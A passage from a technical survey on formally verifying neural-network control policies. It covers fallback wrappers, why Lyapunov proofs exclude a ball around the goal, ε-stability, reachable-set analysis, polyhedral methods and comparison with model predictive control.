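The wrapper therefore inherits the fallback's convergence to the goal set. Malaniya and colleagues state this for a fallback under which the state's distance from the goal set tends to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, where ε is less than 1. If the fallback does not change over time, this already implies convergence with probability 1, because the chance of converging remains at least 1 − ε from every state reached along the way. The assumption is strong, since no controller satisfies it for a bounded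 goal set under persistent Gaussian noise. The framework also assumes a limit on how far the state can move in one step.

This kind of convergence guarantee does not limit how long the system takes to settle. Under further assumptions, including a known rate of convergence for the fallback, Malaniya and colleagues derive bounds on the time to settle and on the expected distance from the goal set. If D is their bound on the expected distance, the chance of exceeding a distance R at some point in the first T steps is at most (T + 1)D/R. For a run of 1,000 steps, this bound is informative only if R is more than 1,001 times D.

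They tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per setting, and counted a trial as successful if the state was in the goal set at the end. The settings differ in how quickly ρ shrinks. "Conservative" has no random selections, and "guarded", "balanced" and "high" rely on the pretrained policy progressively more. Each cell gives the success rate in percent with a poorly trained policy and then with a well-trained one:

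| Task | Conservative | Guarded | Balanced | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 72 / 100 | 12 / 92 |
| Cart and pole, with swing-up | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 77 / 100 |
| Underwater vehicle | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 45 / 100 | 18 / 100 |
| Treasure-collecting robot | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 17 / 6 |

Without the wrapper, the well-trained policies reached the goal in 77 percent of trials on the pendulum, 92 percent on the cart and pole, and 100 percent on the underwater vehicle. The fallback controllers reached it in every trial. Even 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

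The theorem concerns infinitely long runs, so the low rates in the last column do not contradict it. In the "high" setting for the pendulum, ρ is still 0.47 at the end of the 200-step episode, so the fallback has not yet taken over. In the "guarded" setting, ρ has fallen below 0.0001 by then.

The wrapper can also outperform both the policy and the fallback it combines. With the well-trained pendulum policy, the "guarded" setting earned an average return of −203, compared with −341 for the policy alone and −373 for the fallback alone. The fallback supplied 85 percent of the actions, and its share would approach 100 percent as the run got longer. The guarantee of staying near the goal therefore applies to the fallback, and the pretrained policy remains unverified.

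## Why do verifiers leave out a small ball around the goal?

Many proofs about learned controllers leave out a small ball around the goal. Long and colleagues did so because their policies often stop near the goal instead of at it. Other researchers do so even though their controllers may well converge to the goal exactly, because the verifier cannot confirm that the Lyapunov function V decreases inside the ball. In both cases, the published result is that V decreases at every state outside some radius. But only the converging controllers make the goal asymptotically stable, and only for them could better tools extend the proof to the whole ball.

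### Missed goals and hidden decreases

The closed loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) halves its distance from the goal at every step, so the goal is asymptotically stable. With V = x², the decrease in one step is

x² − 0.25x² = 0.75x².

The decrease, 0.75x², is positive at every state except zero, but it shrinks with the square of the distance to the goal. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ cannot distinguish a decrease smaller than that from zero, so it cannot confirm the decrease within about 0.00115 of the goal.

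In the running example, V = x² really does rise at every state within 1/30 of the goal, apart from zero itself. The table compares the two closed loops. It gives the radius outside which V = x² falls by more than the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Radius for x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) | Radius for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0115 | 0.0343 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00115 | 0.03334 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00000115 | 0.03333 |

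Making the tolerance finer shrinks the ball towards nothing for the halving loop, but in the running example the ball stops shrinking at 1/30. Rerunning a verifier with a finer tolerance is therefore an easy way to find out whether a ball will keep shrinking or has a minimum size, as long as the computation still finishes.

Another check is to evaluate the closed loop at states inside the ball. In the running example, 0.02 moves to −0.04, twice as far from the goal, which rounding error could not explain. Such a state shows that the chosen V fails, but the goal may still be stable because a different V might decrease there. In the running example, no V does. The choice of V also affects how much a tolerance hides. For the halving loop, V = |x| falls by 0.5|x|, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ hides the decrease only within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the goal.

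### Why verification fails at the goal

The SMT solver dReal is δ-complete, meaning it gives one of two answers about a condition. "True" means the condition holds exactly. "δ-false" means only that the condition would fail if every inequality in it were tightened by δ. When both answers are correct, the solver may give either.

For the halving loop, the condition is that 0.75x² > 0 at every nonzero state. The tightened version, 0.75x² > δ, is false near zero for every positive δ. So "δ-false" is always a correct answer, even though the original condition is true.

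dReal's method of computing bounds leads to the same obstacle. It splits the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic on each. On a box from a to b, with a positive, V is at least a² and its next value is at most 0.25b², so the check succeeds if b is less than 2a. Ten such boxes reach from 1 down to about 0.001, but no finite number reaches zero. On a box from 0 to b, the lower bound on V is 0 and the upper bound on its next value is 0.25b², so the check fails for every b. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports severe computational bottlenecks near the goal for this reason and restricts dReal to the states outside a ball.

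A safety margin in the decrease condition can require a ball of its own. In 2022, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, trained one network to imitate an unknown plant and another to serve as V. To allow for errors in the imitation, they required dV/dt < −β for a positive constant β. They asked dReal for a state with

‖x‖² ≥ ε at which V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ −β,

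and the proof succeeds if there is no such state. Near an equilibrium dV/dt tends to zero, so it cannot stay below −β there. If dx/dt = −x and V = x², for example, dV/dt is −2x², and a margin of β = 0.02 requires |x| to be more than 0.1. Even an exact solver could not remove this ball.

Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.02 and ε = 0.2 for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, on a region of radius 1.2. In their theory, the excluded ball has radius ε, which would be 0.2, but their query compares ε with the squared distance, so the ball actually excluded has radius √0.2, or about 0.45.

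Mixed-integer programming, which searches for the exact maximum of a function over real and whole-number variables, fails at the goal for a simpler reason. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) divides the region into rectangular cells and maximises V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) over each. A cell passes if the maximum is negative. If the goal is an equilibrium, this difference is exactly zero there, so any cell that contains the goal has a maximum of at least zero and fails, even with perfect arithmetic. In practice the method also introduces approximation error, because it replaces the plant's equations with linear upper and lower bounds on each cell.

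Verifiers that propagate bounds and split boxes have the same trouble with any box that contains the goal. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) makes the excluded set an explicit input to such a verifier. To prove that a function Φ is not negative, the program evaluates Φ at the middle of each box and subtracts the most Φ could fall within the box, given limits on its slope, curvature and third derivatives. It splits the boxes that fail and discards those that lie entirely inside the excluded set.

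The program of Wei and colleagues can also report success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ differ by at most δ. That outcome proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. To be sure of a strict decrease, the user must demand a decrease of more than δ everywhere outside the ball, which again rules out a very small ball. In dReal, by contrast, the tolerance can cause spurious failures, but a result of "true" is exact.

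Exact algebra avoids the difficulty. Anyone can see that 0.75x² is positive for every x other than zero, without dividing the line into boxes. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, derive asymptotic stability in this way for systems in continuous time. Their rule asks for a proof that, for some γ > 0,

V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 whenever 0 < ‖x‖ ≤ γ.

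If V and the equations of motion are polynomials, an algorithm can decide this condition exactly without leaving out a ball around the goal. Tan and Platzer carried out such proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. In *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, Platzer and Qian (2026) report a related result about safety over a limited time. Numerical approximation alone cannot prove such safety when there is no margin of error, but combining it with exact symbolic reasoning can.

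Exact algorithms, however, require a lot of computation and are poorly suited to trained policies. Their algebra doesn't apply to a tanh network, because the network is not a polynomial. It applies in principle to a ReLU network, which is linear on each of its pieces, but there can be an enormous number of pieces. Numerical verifiers therefore have to check most of the state space.

### Conditions with room for error

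If a numerical verifier cannot prove stability at a point, it can be used to prove a weaker property called ε-stability. A closed loop is ε-stable if for every τ ≥ ε there is a radius r > 0 such that trajectories starting within r of the goal stay within τ of it. Ordinary stability requires this for every τ > 0. The running example is ε-stable for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.04, because trajectories that start arbitrarily close to zero eventually reach 0.0495.

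In continuous time, a function V is an ε-Lyapunov function if there are numbers ε′ < ε, 0 < β < α and γ > 0 such that

- V ≥ α at every state in the region outside the ball of radius ε,
- V ≤ β at every state inside the smaller ball of radius ε′,
- dV/dt ≤ −γ at every state in the region outside the smaller ball.

Once a trajectory enters the smaller ball, it never leaves the larger one. To leave, V would have to rise from at most β to at least α, which is impossible because V only falls between the two balls. The trajectory may leave the smaller ball, but it keeps coming back, since V cannot fall indefinitely. The closed loop is therefore ε-stable.

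These conditions suit numerical solvers because every inequality has some slack. If V is an ε-Lyapunov function, a δ-complete solver must return "true" once its tolerance is small enough. The ordinary Lyapunov conditions have no such tolerance. The new conditions also don't require V(0) = 0 or an equilibrium at the goal, and they don't constrain motion inside the smaller ball.

The ball can be extremely small for simple systems. For a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no neural network, dReal has confirmed a degree-six polynomial V with ε = 10⁻¹², which is negligible in practice.

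In discrete time, the condition V ≤ β must also hold at every state reachable in one step from the smaller ball, because a trajectory can jump. With this change, V = |x| passes on [−1, 1] in the running example for ε′ = 0.034 and ε = 0.05. V is at least α = 0.05 outside the larger ball and at most β = 0.0495 one step from the smaller ball. Outside the smaller ball, V falls by at least γ = 0.001 per step. The smallest gap is the 0.0005 between α and β, so a tolerance of 0.0001 is small enough. A hovering policy is therefore no harder for an imprecise solver to verify than a converging one, provided that the ball is large enough to contain the hovering.

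Barrier certificates have a version with slack as well. An ε-barrier function B must satisfy

- B ≤ −ε at every starting state,
- dB/dt ≤ −γ, for some γ > 0, wherever B = −ε.

The set {B ≤ −ε} is then invariant, and the band between −ε and 0 separates it from the unsafe states, where B is positive. If the starting set contains a neighborhood of the goal and {B ≤ 0} fits inside the ball of radius ε, the same function also proves ε-stability. This method may be easier for a policy that hovers near the goal, because its conditions apply only on one surface around the goal.

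Another version lets the state temporarily leave the set B ≤ −ε. For every trajectory that starts in this set, B must be strictly below −ε after a fixed time T and must stay below zero by some margin until then. This also proves safety, but the verifier has to compute trajectories over the whole interval from 0 to T.

The condition resembles recurrence but is stricter, because every trajectory must be inside the set exactly at time T. In the running example, the interval [−0.04, 0.04] is 2-recurrent but fails this test for every T, because the late excursion to 0.0495 can happen exactly at step T.

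### Covering the ball with a second certificate

If the goal is asymptotically stable, a separate proof for the inside of the ball can complete the argument. Early research on neural Lyapunov functions did not include this proof. Zhou and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the goal is asymptotically stable, some neural network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on any invariant set within the region of attraction, except in an arbitrarily small neighborhood of the goal. The theorem needs this exception because its proof uses a network to approximate a true Lyapunov function V. Near the goal, V and its rate of change are both close to zero, so even a small approximation error can reverse their signs.

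The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. It doesn't apply to a policy that only hovers near the goal. Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that dReal verifies V only outside a ball around the goal, and that this ball is not necessarily forward invariant. To prove convergence from the ball to the goal, they assumed that the ball and a slightly larger sublevel set of V lie in a region where a quadratic Lyapunov function already guarantees it.

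Hu and colleagues replace this assumption with a calculation. They train a controller and V together in continuous time, on a state z rescaled so that each variable lies between −1 and 1. After dReal has verified V outside a ball of radius σ, they write the closed loop near the goal as

dz/dt = Az + g(z),

where the matrix A describes the linear part and g is the remainder, which shrinks at least as fast as ‖z‖². If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, there is a positive definite matrix P for which W(z) = zᵀPz decreases along the linear part. With the remainder included,

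dW/dt ≤ −(q − K‖z‖)‖z‖².

Here q measures how fast the linear part lowers W, and K comes from a bound on the curvature of the closed loop. W therefore decreases at every nonzero state within distance s = q/K of the goal.

A trajectory could still leave the ball of radius s, because the sublevel sets of W are ellipsoids instead of balls. So Hu and colleagues take the largest sublevel set of W that fits inside it and call this set R_loc. Trajectories that enter R_loc stay there and converge to the goal. The outer proof brings every trajectory from a sublevel set of V into the ball of radius σ. The two proofs fit together if

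ball of radius σ ⊆ R_loc,

which holds whenever

σ < s·√(λ̲/λ̄),

where λ̲ and λ̄ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. The square root is the same kind of shape factor that enlarged the ultimate bound for elongated sublevel sets.

They tried this on two simulated systems with three state variables each, using a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in dReal:

| System | Excluded radius σ | Largest radius the local proof can cover |
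|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos | 0.1 | 0.8277 |
| Magnetic levitation of an iron ball | 0.04 | 0.0617 |

The Lorenz and levitation results both pass, though the local part is not yet a complete proof. Hu and colleagues take the largest curvature estimated at densely sampled states, which could miss the true maximum. They also sample only the ball of radius σ, but the argument uses the curvature limit K throughout R_loc, which is larger. A guaranteed bound on the curvature over the ball of radius s would fix both problems. The largest radius is inversely proportional to K, so the Lorenz result could still hold if K were about eight times the estimate, while the levitation result would fail if K were more than 1.54 times the estimate.

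The radius σ must be large enough for the solver to resolve the decrease outside the ball and small enough for the local certificate to cover the inside. If no radius meets both conditions, Hu and colleagues retrain the controller. Someone with a fixed controller can only try another V, another P, a finer tolerance or a tighter curvature bound.

The calculation also assumes that the closed loop is twice differentiable near the goal, which may not hold with a ReLU policy. The calculation still works on one of the policy's linear pieces if the goal lies strictly inside it, but if the goal lies on a kink, there is no single matrix A, and the local proof needs a different certificate.

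No such patch exists for the running example, because its equilibrium is unstable. Changing P or tightening the curvature bound would not help, because the inclusion requires a ball from which every trajectory converges to zero. A certificate for convergence to the oscillation could not cover the ball either, because a trajectory that starts exactly at zero stays there.

A policy that settles with a constant offset is easier to deal with. For example, the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.01 comes to rest at 0.02. With V = |x|, the decrease condition fails at some states up to 0.02 from the goal at 0, so the excluded ball needs that radius. But |x − 0.02| halves at every step, so it works as a local certificate over the entire ball. It proves that the state converges to 0.02, which is more informative than an ultimate bound. For a trained policy, one would have to locate the resting point and then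 linearise the closed loop there instead of at the goal.

### What a reader needs to know about the ball

Ledesma Martin and Pauli have no local certificate. They write that leaving out the ball can give practical stability under suitable conditions on Lipschitz continuity, invariance and the equilibrium, but does not establish asymptotic stability. A Lipschitz constant for the closed loop limits how far a state in the ball can move in one step. Invariance must then keep the state near the goal after that step.

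In their proposition about regions of attraction, they assume that V decreases at every state except zero and conclude that trajectories converge to the equilibrium. Their verifier does not check the states in the ball, so the regions they report, with areas up to 1,511 for a simulated pendulum, are regions of attraction only if V also decreases there. They give no radius for the ball. They shift V so that it is exactly zero at the goal, but they describe the controller as a plain ReLU network, which need not output exactly the action that holds the plant there. The plant could therefore settle slightly away from the goal, inside the ball, without the verifier detecting it. The controllers start as imitations of a linear-quadratic regulator, so the goal may well be asymptotically stable, but it would take a local check to find out.

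For an excluded ball to support a practical guarantee in discrete time, a paper has to report

- the radius of the ball, in units that a user can compare with the task's tolerance,
- the farthest that the state can land from the goal in one step from inside the ball,
- an invariant set that contains both the ball and these landing points, and that lies within the verified region.

For the running example these are 0.034, 0.0495 and [−0.0495, 0.0495]. The controller does not permanently meet a tolerance of 0.04, although the radius alone would suggest that it does.

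The invariant set can extend much farther from the goal than the ball or a single jump out of it. Suppose that V = x₁² + 100x₂², the ball has radius 0.01, and a state in it can jump to x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.02. V is 0.04 at this landing point, and the sublevel set {V ≤ 0.04} extends to x₁ = 0.2. The decrease condition would allow the state to drift that far along x₁ before returning to the ball, so the proven accuracy is 0.2, ten times the landing point's distance from the goal.

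In continuous time the state cannot jump, so the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball is enough. Wei and colleagues handle this case well because they include the ball in their claim, which is uniform ultimate boundedness instead of convergence. They also require the ball to lie inside a sublevel set within the region. If V lies between α₁(‖x‖) and α₂(‖x‖), where α₁ and α₂ are increasing functions, and the ball has radius μ, their ultimate bound for trajectories that start close enough to the goal is α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)). This generalizes the bound μ√(q/p) for bowl-shaped V. However, they prove only that α₁ and α₂ exist, so a user who wants a number must still compute it from V.

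Units also matter, because many methods rescale the state before training. Hu and colleagues' radius of 0.04 for the levitated ball is in rescaled units, with one unit of air gap equal to 1.5 millimetres. The excluded region therefore extends only 0.06 millimetres from the target height, where the air gap is 7 millimetres. That would be accurate enough for many tasks without any local certificate, as long as the invariant set around the region is not much larger.

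## How hard is each guarantee to verify for a fixed neural policy?

Verifying a policy with a certificate requires finding a candidate function or set and then checking that its conditions hold. Checking is usually much easier. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on neural controllers and Lyapunov functions that an earlier project had trained. The check took 129 seconds for a cart and pole, with four state variables, and 217 seconds for a planar take-off aircraft, with six. The aircraft check left out part of the region to keep the speed comparison fair, since the earlier project's code had also left it out.

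Even a correct certificate can be hard to confirm. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had language models propose certificates for 105 problems and confirmed 81 using SMT solvers and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. SMT solvers alone could not confirm 22 of those 81, even though the certificates and policies were formulas, not neural networks.

The check is the same whether or not the policy is fixed. If it fails, a joint training algorithm can adjust both the policy and the certificate, but with a fixed policy, an algorithm can adjust only the certificate.

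### What has to be proved

In the table, F is the closed-loop map, B is a ball around the goal, G is the goal region and γ is a positive number. V is a continuous function, and the level ℓ is at most v₀. For asymptotic stability, V must also be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere.

| Guarantee | Formula to prove | Region it covers | Copies of the policy | What a counterexample means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
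| Invariance of S | F(x) ∈ S | All of S | 1 | S is not invariant, but another set may be |
| Ultimate boundedness | V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − γ outside B; V(F(x)) ≤ ℓ inside B | {V ≤ v₀} and B | 1 | V, B or ℓ is unsuitable; a larger bound may hold |
| Reach-and-stay in G | V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − γ outside G; F(x) ∈ G inside G | {V ≤ v₀} and G | 1 | V is unsuitable, or the state can leave G |
| Multi-step decrease | V(Fⁱ(x)) ≤ V(x) − γ for some i from 1 to M | {V ≤ v₀} outside B | M | V or M is unsuitable |
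| Asymptotic stability | V(F(x)) < V(x) | {V ≤ v₀} except the goal itself | 1 | V is unsuitable, or the goal is not stable |

A counterexample here is an actual state at which the formula fails. If the verifier runs out of time or precision without finding one, the result is not evidence against the policy or the certificate.

Most counterexamples show only that the certificate is invalid. A counterexample in which the state leaves G shows real behavior of the policy, though it may start from a state that no trajectory of interest visits.

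Four of the five formulas contain a single copy of the policy, so network size does not explain why some guarantees are harder to verify than others. The states near the goal matter more. A hovering policy can satisfy the first four formulas if B, G and S are large enough, but it cannot satisfy the last.

### Limits from complexity theory

If the plant is linear, the sets have flat sides and V is piecewise affine, each formula in the table reduces to questions of whether some input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output violate a linear inequality. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) mentions this result as an obstacle to verifying neural controllers.

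The problem is in NP because a violation is easy to confirm. Once someone says which ReLU units are active, the network is a single linear function, and linear programming can find the violating input. But N units have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive, and ReLU units can encode logical puzzles. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 exactly when at least one of a, b and c is 1. A network can combine thousands of such clauses, so a fast method for every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind. This is a statement about the worst case, and verifiers handle many networks with hundreds of units.

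Without a given certificate, the situation is worse. In 2001 Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis studied saturated linear systems, which obey

x(k+1) = clip(Ax(k), −1, 1),

with the clip applying to each variable separately. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix A, whether all trajectories converge to zero. They proved the same for continuous piecewise affine systems with three state variables. Since a ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise affine function, the result carries over to linear plants under ReLU policies. The reason is that such systems can imitate a computer, with the state playing the part of its memory, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

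Restricting the question to a bounded region does not by itself make it decidable. The state of a saturated linear system is inside the cube from −1 to 1 after a single step, so the undecidable question is already about a bounded region. A certificate does help, because each formula in the table involves only a fixed number of steps.

Verification is also easier when the guarantee holds with a margin. Suppose every trajectory from a bounded starting set would be in the goal region from some step T onward, even if a disturbance moved the state by up to δ at every step. A verifier can then divide the state space into cells no more than δ across, compute the set of possible next states at each step, and enlarge that set to include every cell it touches. Enlarging adds only states within δ of a possible next state, so some disturbed trajectory could reach every state in the enlarged sets. These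 sets therefore lie in the goal region from step T onward. They are made from finitely many cells, so the sequence of sets must eventually repeat, which completes the proof. A verifier that does not know δ can keep halving the cells, but this search never ends if the property is false.

The amount of computation grows with the number of cells. With 100 cells per state variable, there are 10,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. Verifiers that split boxes also face exponential growth, since halving a box once along each of n variables makes 2ⁿ boxes. They can avoid much of this computation by splitting only where a bound is too loose.

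A looser tolerance can therefore greatly reduce the computation a proof requires. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.0005, so covering [−1, 1] takes about 4,000 cells. A tolerance of 0.06 leaves a margin of 0.0105, which reduces the count to about 190. This is a 21-fold reduction in one dimension, and the same ratio along each of six variables would reduce the number of cells by a factor of about 86 million.

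### Reachable sets and a small invariant set

A verifier can prove reach-and-stay without a Lyapunov function. From the set R₀ of starting states, it computes a set R₁ that contains every successor of a state in R₀, then computes R₂ from R₁ in the same way, and so on. If some R_N lies inside an invariant set S, every trajectory is in S at step N and stays there.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) cover the arrival part of this argument in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. They compute the sets R₁ to R_N for a linear plant under a neural policy, then check whether R_N lies in the goal set and whether any of the sets touches an obstacle. If R_N lies in the goal set, the state is in the goal set at step N. It never leaves if the goal set is also invariant, or if R_N lies in an invariant set inside it.

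In the running example, the set S = [−0.05, 0.05] is invariant. The exact reachable sets from [−1, 1] after one, two and three steps have the half-widths calculated earlier, 0.45, 0.175 and 0.0495. The third set lies inside S, so the proof is complete after three steps.

A verifier usually has to replace the exact sets with larger ones. The result then depends on how it bounds the policy:

| Bound on the action | Half-width after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
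|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest action over the whole set | 1.95 | 3.76 | 7.18 |
| Between the lines −0.7x − 0.05 and −0.7x + 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.2125 |
| Between lines chosen afresh at each step | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.0495 |

The method in the first row bounds the plant and the policy separately, which again discards the cancellation between them. Everett and colleagues attribute roughly this approach to earlier work and instead bound the action by linear functions of the state, as in the other two rows.

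The tightness of the bound depends heavily on the choice of line. At the third step, the policy lies below the line −1.2x + 0.0495 for every state within 0.175 of the goal. Adding the plant's 1.2x cancels the state and leaves an upper bound of 0.0495, which is exact, without splitting the interval. The same line is enough to prove that S is invariant.

When linear bounds over the whole starting set are too loose, Everett and colleagues split the set and bound each part separately. They report reachable sets that are five times less conservative than those from an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, and that take 150 times less computing time. They also applied their method to a system with 270 state variables. However, they computed reachable sets only over a finite number of steps, which is easier than finding a certificate for a system of that size.

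### Errors that accumulate

Each enlarged set is the starting point for the next, so errors can build up. Suppose a closed loop with two state variables rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth at every step. After ten steps, a square of starting states has shrunk to 0.107 of its original width. If the verifier encloses the rotated square in an upright one at every step, it widens the set by a factor of √2 each time. Since 0.8 × √2 is about 1.13, the computed set grows by 13 percent per step. After ten steps it is 3.4 times as wide as the original square and 32 times as wide as the true set.

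Strong convergence can absorb such errors. In the running example, a computed half-width of 0.185 instead of 0.175 after step 2 would still lead to a half-width of 0.0495 after step 3. Slow approaches to the goal are harder to verify, as Mandal and colleagues found with a docking manoeuvre of about 50 steps.

Modern tools reduce the error by recording how the state variables depend on one another. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, combine linear bounds for the network with Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. They warn that the error can still accumulate over long horizons. Their experiments include systems with up to 72 dimensions, but they also train controllers to keep the reachable sets small. A user with a fixed policy can apply the bounds but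 not the training. Of the other tools they describe, CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR and CROWN-Reach compute guaranteed enclosures, whereas GoTube gives only a statistical guarantee.

Several of these tools have taken part in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition with a category for neural controllers. The organisers supply trained networks, so the policies are fixed. The tasks typically cover a finite time window, so success does not show that the state stays in the goal region afterward, and proving that would still require an invariant set.

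### Exact polyhedral methods

A ReLU policy with a piecewise affine plant does not require the approximation. Xiang and colleagues compute the exact output of each network layer as a union of polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat sides. A layer with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and each may produce a separate polytope for the next layer to process.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) lists only the combinations of active and inactive units that occur. Its program starts in one linear region of the network, finds the neighboring regions by linear programming and continues from there. The paper cites evidence that a network with N units and n inputs has roughly Nⁿ regions, far fewer than the 2ᴺ possible combinations. One of its networks has 40 units and imitates an oscillator with two state variables. That network has about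 10¹² possible combinations and an estimated 1,600 regions by the Nⁿ rule, but the program found 248.

The rule also shows why this approach suits systems with few state variables. A network with 256 units would have around 65,000 regions with two inputs and four billion with four. Joining copies of a network also multiplies the number of regions. When Vincent and Schwager joined ten copies of the oscillator network to look ten steps ahead, the number rose from 248 to 33,946.

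One way to prove convergence is to look for a fixed point in each region and check the eigenvalues of the linear map there. The next step is to construct a small invariant set around each stable fixed point, then apply the reachable-set argument in reverse to find the states that reach that set in one step, two steps and so on.

The running example has no stable fixed point, but the backward calculation can start from any invariant set. Starting from [−0.05, 0.05], it reproduces the rows of the earlier step-counting table. This proves that the state reaches the interval and stays there, but not that it converges to a point.

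Vincent and Schwager's largest example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centerline, up to 5 metres, and its heading, up to 15 degrees to either side. They combined a controller, a model of the camera images and a model of the motion into a single network for the closed loop. Listing the network's 93,298 regions took 44 hours.

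They found two stable fixed points and an unstable one. At most one of the stable points can be the goal, so from some starting states the aircraft settles elsewhere. For each stable point, they computed a region from which every trajectory converges to that point. This is the information an engineer needs about a policy that settles with an offset. The result is exact for the network, but the network only approximates the camera and the aircraft. Applying the result to the real aircraft would require a bound on the approximation error and an invariant set that tolerates that error.

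### Comparing the policy with a known controller

A certificate is much easier to find if the policy resembles a controller already known to work. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) compares a fixed network with model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead at each time step and applies only the first action. Engineers often train networks to imitate MPC because a network is faster to evaluate.

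To find the largest difference between the two controllers, Schwan and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer program. A unit y = max(0, z), whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, becomes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hβ, y ≤ z − l(1 − β), with β equal to 0 or 1.

If β is 1, these inequalities force y = z, and if β is 0, they force y = 0. The solver then branches on the values of β instead of splitting the state space. The MPC has a similar encoding, with a binary variable for each of its constraints.

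The test plant is a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The MPC tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the action. The network has two hidden layers of 50 units, and its action differs from the MPC's by at most 0.073. Therefore, from every state at which the MPC has a valid plan, the network keeps current and voltage within their limits and the state converges to a small invariant set.

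Schwan and colleagues also show how to get exact convergence by switching from the network to a linear controller inside the invariant set. This changes the policy, so only the weaker guarantee is available if the policy must stay fixed.

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, give separate conditions for the two guarantees. If the largest difference between the network and the MPC is below a threshold, the state converges to a neighborhood of the goal. If the slope of the difference near the goal is also below a threshold, and the neighborhood is small enough, the state converges to the goal itself.

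The running example illustrates both conditions. The known controller is u = −0.7x, which halves the state at every step. The policy differs from it by the switch, whose size is at most 0.05. By the earlier c/α bound, the state therefore stays within about 0.1 of the goal in the long run. If the switch had a slope below 0.5, the state would converge to the goal, because its distance from the goal would still shrink at every step. But the switch has a slope of 50, so this condition fails, as it must because the goal is unstable.

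The two controllers must also agree exactly at the goal. A constant difference between them has zero slope, so a policy that settles with an offset, like the earlier loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.01, can pass the slope test without converging to the goal.

Fabiani and Goulart tested networks for chains of two to four oscillating masses, with four to eight state variables. All six networks met the condition for the neighborhood, and the calculations took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. Four also met the slope condition, but the other two had slopes of 1.49 and 0.8, above their limits of 0.14 and 0.1. In simulations, those two performed almost as well as the MPC, so a failed slope test is weak evidence of bad behaviour.

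Fabiani and Goulart set a tuning parameter near its limit to get thresholds that tolerate a large difference, but this slows the guaranteed convergence. Here too, an engineer would need the size of the neighborhood and a deadline for reaching it before relying on the result.

Schwan and colleagues applied the same conditions to another small system, a mass that a force pushes along a line. The conditions for convergence to a neighborhood allowed the controllers to differ by up to 0.1673, while those for exact convergence allowed only 0.0010. Large enough networks met the looser limit, but none met the stricter one.

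A direct test of whether the MPC's planned cost decreases at every step under the network was more successful. This cost serves as the Lyapunov function, so nobody has to search for one. The test proved asymptotic stability for most of the networks, including small ones that had failed even the condition for settling in a neighborhood of the goal. It can't prove asymptotic stability for a policy that settles near the goal but not at it, and it requires solving a harder type of optimization problem.

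The solving time of mixed-integer methods grows exponentially with the number of units and layers. It depends much less on the number of state variables, and Fabiani and Goulart found that the number of control inputs mattered more. These methods may therefore suit a small network on a plant with many state variables, whereas box splitting suits a larger network on a plant with few.

Their main limitation is that they need a stabilizing controller similar to the policy. The networks in both papers learned to imitate the MPC, so the differences were small. A policy from reinforcement learning may solve the same task quite differently. One can still compare it with any stabilizing controller, but if the two differ greatly, the guarantee is only that the system settles within a large neighborhood of the goal.

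### How far joint training gets

Systems that train the policy and certificate together indicate what current verifiers can manage under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues penalise large network weights to tighten the bounds, and construct the policy so that the goal is an equilibrium. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* also builds in the equilibrium, but works in continuous time, where the verifier must also bound derivatives. The table's discrete-time rows with joint training come from Yang and colleagues.

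| Plant | State variables | Origin of the policy | What the proof establishes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, discrete time | 2 | Joint training | Convergence to the goal | 33 seconds |
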